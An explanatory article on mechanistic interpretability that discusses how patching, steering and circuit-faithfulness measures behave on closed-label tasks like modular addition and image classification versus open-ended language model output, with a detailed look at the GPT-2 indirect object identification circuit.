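# Why mechanistic claims about AI models get harder when their output is open-ended

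## What a mechanistic claim needs from a model's output

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. Researchers guess which parts of a trained network carry out a piece of a task, then test this by altering those parts and running the network again. The field is young, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists its unsolved problems, as compiled by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions.

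This work usually produces mechanistic claims, which are claims that a named internal part of a model causes a stated feature of its behaviour. To support one, a researcher has to measure the behaviour before and after altering the part. This is easy in a closed-label task, such as image classification, where the network has a short list of possible answers known in advance. There is no such list when a chatbot writes a letter or an agent carries out a series of actions on a computer, so the output is open-ended. Someone must then decide what to measure, and the quality of that decision limits how good the claim can be.

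### The basic tools

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, for how well that token would come next. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as a function from a prompt to one logit per vocabulary entry. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software that runs the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

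The model passes a prompt through a stack of layers to produce logits. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. One complete run from prompt to logits is called a forward pass.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A good probe shows only that the activations contain this information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. The probe would then succeed on a layer that plays no part in refusing.

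Activation patching goes further by changing the model's activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) works through an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved value, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer locates the parts that handle the landmark. The direction of copying matters. For example, if the answer depends on two parts both working, breaking one in a good run ruins the answer, but repairing only one in a broken run doesn't restore it.

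A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. In the common method, as described in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), researchers average the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that lack it. They then multiply the difference by a strength α and add it to the activations while the model runs.

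### The general form of the claim

Patching and steering both yield evidence of the same shape. Write y for the model's output, h for the activation of some component c, and h′ for the value the researcher puts in its place. The effect of the intervention is then

Δ = E[ M(y) | do(h := h′) ] − E[ M(y) ]

where E is the average over a set of prompts and "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks that somebody set the value and did not merely observe it. M is the output measure, the rule that turns an output into a number. In words: intervening on c changes M by Δ, on these prompts. For steering, h′ is simply h plus the scaled vector.

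A large Δ does not show whether other components could do the same job, or whether the effect would hold on different prompts. Researchers often word their claims more strongly than Δ supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods could support. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and did not call the findings unreliable.

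In a classifier, y is one of K labels, and the task largely determines M, which can be the probability of the right label, its logit, or the share of answers that are correct. The choice among these can still matter. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the choice mattered when they patched factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Their ratio for the effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when they measured by probability and 1.22 when they measured by logit difference, the logit of one chosen token minus the logit of another. This kind of disagreement is manageable because all the candidate measures come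 from the same forward pass, so a careful researcher can compute every one and see where they differ.

In a text generator, y is a string of T tokens from a vocabulary V, so the output space, the set of possible outputs, contains |V|ᵀ strings. A small network trained on arithmetic modulo 113 has 113 possible answers. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens, the length of one longish sentence. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain 10⁸⁰ atoms.

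A rule such as "count the words" applies to any string, so a large number of possible outputs is not a problem by itself. But the interesting rules are harder to write down and harder to evaluate.

### Where open-ended output gets in the way

An open-ended task doesn't come with an output measure. If the question is whether some component makes a model flatter its users, no particular logit measures flattery. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* that earlier work on locating and steering behaviour mostly avoided this problem by choosing behaviours that show in one token or a few, such as the word "wedding", or the phrase "As an AI" as a sign of refusal. More diffuse behaviours need a human judge or an LLM grader, which is a language model that sorts or scores another model's output. Both are expensive, and their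 verdicts are partly subjective. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, also criticises them as coarse. A component that contributes a little to a behaviour may shift a logit slightly without changing a grader's verdict.

Their own way out is to fix two whole responses in advance. For the question "What is time?" they collect one answer in prose and one in verse. They then run the model on the prompt asking for prose, patch in one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) from the run that asked for verse, and compute

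log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer).

This measure extends the logit difference to a whole paragraph and gives a smooth number without a judge. It helped on some tasks but not others. With one steering method on the model Qwen-14B, the heads picked by patching with this measure induced refusal with an average success of 0.48, against 0.18 for heads picked by probes and 0.20 for random ones. On verse, with the same model and method, the heads picked by probes reached 0.45 and those picked by patching reached 0.20. The team still used an LLM grader to judge whether the steering had succeeded.

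The measure is easier to defend when a correct answer exists. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read values off bar charts. It sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the right number and compares the total with the total for a wrong number, so the measure covers the whole number rather than only its first digits. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) averages logits over an entire continuation. This doesn't require a correct answer, but it can average a strong effect at one token with no effect at the next fifty.

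A second problem is that many strings can mean the same thing. A classifier's classes are mutually exclusive, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different outputs that give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model asked for the capital of France assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these strings, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.94. Merging the two strings that mean the same thing lowers it to 0.33, so most of the measured uncertainty was about phrasing.

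The same arithmetic can distort the measured effect of an intervention. A patch that moved 0.4 of probability from "Paris" to "It's Paris" would register as a large effect under any measure that tracks one string, even though the answer is the same. The verse measure has the opposite weakness, since a patched model that switched to verse but wrote a different poem would score low. Kuhn and colleagues' remedy is to group sampled answers using a second model that checks whether each implies the other. Its judgments matched their own hand labels on 300 answers 92.7% of the time for one set of trivia questions and 95.5% for a set of conversational ones. Those answers were short and factual, and it is much less clear how to decide whether two letters of advice mean the same thing.

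Randomness is another difficulty. In a closed-label task, a single forward pass gives the exact probability of every label. A text generator draws its tokens at random, so one run shows only one draw. The problem is worse for reasoning models because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is inadequate evidence about what caused a decision, since the model defines a distribution over many chains. Researchers can't write out that distribution in full, but they can sample from it.

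Measuring how often a model does something can take many sampled runs. If a model does something in 30% of runs, 100 runs estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Detecting an intervention that lowers the rate to 25%, at two standard errors, takes about 640 runs with the intervention and 640 without. Testing every component multiplies the number of runs by the number of components. Researchers can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did to build their pairs of responses. This makes the output repeatable, but it shows only one path through the output space, which may not be a path the model often takes in use.

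The last difficulty is feedback, because each token becomes part of the input for the next step. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Beyond the Opening*. They took chains of thought on school mathematics problems that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only that first token to "To", kept the next 199 tokens the same, and let the model continue from there. In the smallest of their three models, the average remaining length fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

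Standard patching does not suit open-ended output well. It works at one fixed position, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes. That paper's method patches the positions of a reasoning text one at a time, taking about 30 seconds for each on a single graphics processor. The results at individual tokens were so noisy that the analysis averages them by part of speech. With an agent, output also feeds back through the outside world. The agent's command alters a file, and the altered file comes back as input, so a small early difference can leave two trajectories (the full sequences of reasoning, actions and observations) with no steps in common to compare.

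### The objection that every step is a classification

A sceptic could reply that this exaggerates the contrast, because a language model is itself a classifier. At each step it picks one of 50,257 labels, and we can read the logits directly. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its steps. On this view, anyone who understood every step would understand the string.

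The premise is correct, and it explains why patching works on language models at all. M is as available for a single step as it is for any classifier. But the labels at each step are tokens like "the" and a comma. People want to explain behaviours such as whether a model deceives a user, whether it sticks to a plan, or how long its chain of thought runs, and these are properties of long strings, not of single tokens.

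*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two ways to patch a task whose answer has several tokens. Next-token patching scores each step as if the model had produced the expected tokens so far. It takes little compute, but it doesn't measure what happens after the model produces a different token. Joint-token patching compares the distribution over whole strings with and without the intervention. The sceptic needs this comparison, but for 20 tokens of GPT-2 output it requires a sum over 10⁹⁴ terms, so in practice it has to be estimated by sampling. The paper makes the comparison with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, which also counts changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same.

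Liu and colleagues' experiment partly supports the sceptic. A tenth of the positions accounted for roughly 69 to 82% of the difference that the first token made to later predictions. When the team stopped the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between chains beginning "First" and chains beginning "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%. So a few steps can account for most of an effect on a whole string. But the step-by-step comparison only identified those positions as candidates. To show that they affected length, the researchers had to choose length as the measure and generate complete new continuations.

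### Questions that restore a short list

How open-ended an output is depends partly on what the researcher asks. Even a model that could write anything is back to two labels when it answers a yes-or-no question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used this to study whether a model's earlier answer sways its next one. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked whether chess is physically demanding, so the two conversations differed in exactly one token. The measure was the shift in the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", counting variants in capitalisation and spacing together. It was clean enough to let Armstrong test 3,600 pairs of questions on 22 models. Removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of the effect in any model.

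The list of answers needs checking, because the model can still put its probability on outputs outside it. *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses the two answers A and B, counts a patch as having flipped the answer only if A and B together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability. Without that condition, a patch that merely broke the model could be counted as one that switched its answer.

A finding can depend on the setting even when the list of possible answers is short. In one of Armstrong's models, a circuit of attention heads reads the earlier answer. Changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) made the same heads push in the opposite direction, although the answers were still "Yes" and "No".

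## Networks with a fixed answer set: modular addition and image classification

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete mechanistic explanations of a trained network. This very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was trained to add two whole numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, units that each compute one number. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives a logit, or score, to each of the 113 possible answers.

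There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### How the network adds

The trained network treats numbers as angles on a circle, much as a clock does with hours, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On circle k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network first converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. Its attention heads and neurons then combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

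cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The output weights compare the result with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b)) sin(wₖc)

This last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

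For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn around the circle. The number 70 lands at 76/113 of a turn and 60 lands at 49/113. Together they make 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The number 17 also lands at 12/113, so the cosine of the angle between it and the sum is 1. But 25 lands at 11/113, where the cosine is 0.998, so this circle barely separates the right answer from a wrong one. Other circles separate them better. At frequency 35, for example, 17 and 25 are almost opposite each other, and the cosine for 25 is −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4.

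The particular frequencies have no special meaning. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a similar small network and traces the choice of frequencies to its random initial weights.

### How the team checked the explanation

The first evidence was in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable presence in the weights that encode the input, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

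The team then ran ablations, experiments that delete part of a computation to see how the results change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error used in training. Deleting any other frequency did not raise it, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. So the explanation correctly identified which parts of the computation the network needed and which were unnecessary.

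Because the answer set is fixed and the inputs are few, the network's entire behaviour fits in a table of about 1.44 million logits (12,769 inputs × 113 answers). A formula with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in that table. Researchers did not have to sample or judge outputs, and they could average an ablation's effect over every possible input.

Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study training. They computed a "restricted" loss using only the five key frequencies, and an "excluded" loss with those frequencies removed. They found from these measures that the circuit, the set of parts that carries out the addition, formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers.

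These measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm, and the team could not use them to predict when the jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also reports a later theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. That theory predicted two new training effects, which experiments then confirmed.

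### A second algorithm for the same sum

A network can add correctly without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They named the algorithm above the Clock and found another, the Pizza, in a network whose attention was fixed in advance.

The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the thin slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This works badly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The logits show this weakness as an extra factor:

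Clock: cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Using several circles makes up for it. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

The full table of logits can distinguish two networks that both add correctly, which accuracy can't do. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%, so a wrong formula can fit quite well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this with artificial data, in which each formula explains 81% of the variance produced by the other. The paper therefore also checks whether the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts.

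Modest changes to a network's width or attention strength switched it from one algorithm to the other. A finding about one trained network therefore may not apply to another that does the same task.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a 2025 framework that unifies all the known addition algorithms. The paper also extends the Clock to modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had found no simple pattern of frequencies. The pattern appears once the numbers are relabelled by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

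### Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from the mid-2010s that assigns each picture to one of 1,000 named classes, such as "Labrador retriever". A group at OpenAI spent years studying its neurons and the connections between them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that many of the neurons detect recognisable things and that their connections form circuits people can understand.

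Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested the idea in several ways. Feature visualisation, a method that adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible, consistently produced pictures of curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them, and the neuron turned out to have responded most strongly to the images labelled as curves. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next started.

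The weights gave a further check. Each detector receives positive input from simpler curve detectors lined up along its preferred curve, and negative input from those with the opposite orientation. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights were set by hand to follow this design. Its neurons responded to test curves much as the original detectors did.

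This is good evidence that an image contains a curve when a neuron fires strongly. The evidence that curves reliably make the neuron fire strongly is weaker, since most of the images that Cammarata's labels would count as curves produced little or no response. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team expected to spend a week on this one family of neurons but spent months.

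The fixed list of classes let researchers trace a neuron's influence to the output. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) multiplied a unit's activation by the rate at which each class's score rose with it to estimate the unit's contribution to all 1,000 classes. They found, for example, that a floppy-ear detector supported "Labrador retriever". The estimate is only approximate because the method doesn't change anything in the network. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reported a direct test in which deleting a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Andrade (2025) extracted a separate circuit for each of several categories, and these circuits kept an average of 90.9% of the full network's accuracy.

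Many neurons were hard to explain this way because they respond to several unrelated things. One fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent activations as combinations of a few features at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed, and to split some of the mixed neurons into simpler parts.

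### Explanations that looked right and weren't

Some other popular tools for image classifiers were much less reliable. A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which pixels mattered most to the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. These maps looked plausible because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without training. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test.

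Later researchers found problems with the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised how the test scores similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that two maps can remain similar because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the current view, which is that a method has to pass such checks but can still be uninformative if it does.

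Researchers can instead delete the highlighted pixels and measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Even here, the results can depend on whether they track confidence in the correct class or in the class the network predicted, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes.

Feature visualisations can also be made misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthetic visualisation. With this circuit, a unit that responds to feathers in photographs yields a picture of a doughnut when visualised. Altering the visualisations of every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

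The team also examined networks that had not been sabotaged and found that visualisations activated largely different units from natural images of the same class. A visualisation may therefore be a poor guide to how a network processes photographs. The case for curve detectors holds up fairly well because it also rests on natural images, drawn curves, the weights and the hand-built copy. A claim about a neuron is much weaker if it rests mainly on the neuron's visualisation.

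### Closed output, small size and simple tasks

The modular addition network had a short list of possible answers, but it was also tiny and did a task whose mathematics was already well understood. Its size and the known mathematics helped make a mechanistic explanation possible, so it is easy to overstate the role of the short answer list.

InceptionV1 helps separate the effect of a fixed answer set from the effect of network size. Its list of answers is fixed, but it has about 10,000 neurons and accepts any image, so nobody can check every input. In 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of those neurons quite well, and said that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. The fixed list of classes let the group measure the effect of deleting a head detector, but it did not make the other 7,000 neurons easier to understand. In the addition study, Nanda and colleagues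 could check every input because there were so few. They also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of training progress applied to one specific task.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) keeps the simple task but removes the list of labels. It trains an image generator to take pictures representing a and b and draw the picture representing their sum. The output is a grid of pixels, yet the same products of sines and cosines appear inside the network. This suggests that researchers could find the trigonometric algorithm mainly because the task has a simple mathematical structure. The output is still far from fully open, because every drawing has a correct class to compare it with.

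Identifying the curve detectors didn't depend much on the class list either. Researchers measured the neurons' activations, which are numbers whatever kind of output the network produces.

Because the set of answers was fixed, researchers could measure exactly how an intervention affected every possible answer. They could also use the logits to tell networks running the Clock algorithm from those running the Pizza algorithm, even when both gave the same answers. Measurements should be just as precise in a larger model with a short list of answers, but researchers could no longer check every input or be confident that they had found every part of the model that matters.

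## Choosing between two names: a circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can continue a text with any of 50,257 tokens. Researchers can still approximate a closed-label task by choosing prompts where only two continuations interest them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification. They wanted to find the circuit that makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John".

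They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, each a single token, and measured

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name was more likely than the wrong one on 99.3% of them. Raising e to the logit difference gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Since e^3.56 is about 35, "Mary" is typically about 35 times as likely as "John".

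But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. On a prompt with these average values, "John" would have a probability of 49% / 35 = 1.4%, and the other 50,255 tokens would share the remaining 49.6%.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token position, a head spreads its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from wherever the attention is high. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for the whole of the rest of the network, so it mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. To separate them, the team introduced path patching:

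1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activation of every head.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and save the activations again.
3. Run the original prompt once more, with one head set to its value from step 2 and all the others held at their values from step 1. The change can't reach the logits through another head.
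4. Record how far the logit difference moves.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. The team then repeated the procedure, measuring effects on the inputs of those heads instead, to find which earlier heads influenced them, and continued backwards through the model. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
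| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
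| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Help to produce the name when the name movers are disabled |

The team tested the main roles separately. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. When they passed a name's representation directly through one of these heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

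The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for where the repeated name first stood and one for which name it was. By patching in activations from altered sentences, the team could reverse each signal on its own. A simple sum described the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, which means the model preferred "John" in that case. The position of the repeated name mattered more than its identity.

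When the team disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. The negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, were also unexpected. The team had no firm explanation for them but speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit keeps

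Circuit faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. The test left the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, in place. Disabling all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit accounts only for the part that attention plays.

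In a stricter test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference itself. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful but failed the stricter test more easily, so high faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

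The circuit did help to predict a mistake. It finds the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, so a second "Mary" should cause errors. When the team inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" there instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

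### What the two-name measure leaves out

If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the logit difference stays the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* counts this as an advantage, since a head that promotes every name doesn't help the model choose between them. But it also means that the circuit explains only why the model favors one name over the other, not why it produces a name at all. "John gave a drink to the bartender" is also good English, but the logit difference doesn't account for that continuation.

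GPT-2 small's measured accuracy on the task depends on which tokens the right name is compared with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.3% when the right name only had to be more likely than the other name, and 79.7% when it had to be the most likely of all tokens. In most of the failures under the stricter rule, the most likely token was probably neither name.

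The logit difference also measures only the model's choice of name. It would be the same whether the model went on to write that Mary finished the drink or gave it back.

### Changing the measure or the ablation

Even within this narrow task, the choice of measure affects which heads a researcher finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched single heads after changing the second "John" to "Mary". Both negative name movers stood out when their effects were measured by logit difference, but only one did when they were measured by probability. In the altered prompt, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to stand out, and the other negative name mover lowered it by 0.022.

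The results also depended on which words were changed. Changing the second "John" left most of the name movers undetected, while changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every technique.

The 87% faithfulness figure is just as sensitive. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They disabled whole heads or single connections between them, at every token position or only at those the circuit specified. They replaced the activations with an average or with the value from another prompt. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored "Mary" over "John" by more than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored "John". The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%.

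The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On real prompts, individual scores varied so widely that a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

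Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to differences in what information each type of ablation removes. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its mechanism was known exactly. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The connection looked unnecessary when they swapped in an activation from another prompt, because the position information stayed intact. Replacing the activation with zeros destroyed that information and made the connection look essential.

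Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so it isolates the choice between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. The two ablations define different tasks, and neither is correct in general.

### Several circuits for one task

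Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Later methods search automatically through the connections between a model's parts. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of these connections, and testing each one by patching takes a separate run, so many methods use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients (the rates at which the output measure changes with each activation). Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in these estimates comes from how later layers respond to the changed activation. Their correction reduced the error by up to 82% in an eight-billion-parameter model.

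Automation makes it easy to repeat a search, and the results often disagree. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. This produced two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of these sizes. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

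One of their circuits has just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It still preferred the right name on 86.7% of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, this head is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. A likely explanation is that, without the signals that usually direct its attention, the head lowers the logit of every name in the sentence, and lowers "John" more because it appears twice. If so, the circuit passes the two-name test by a shortcut, and its success is weak evidence of how the intact model chooses.

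The choice of measure also affected how much the circuits varied. With one search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of 0.064 when the search optimised only the task's answer, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to connections that the second search keeps to match the probabilities of the other tokens. The first search ignores those tokens, so more circuits can satisfy its measure.

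But circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks that used different parts for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

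Chen and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy and overlap, which can't show whether two circuits compute the same thing. Their results are mixed on whether the name task has a common core. The 11 shared connections alone were enough for over 90% accuracy, and when the team excluded the three-connection circuit from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80%. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits without those three connections. The model may therefore handle the name task as two separate tasks, one for each order.

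### One circuit for several mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this kind of mixture. They combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On their scale, a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

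| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

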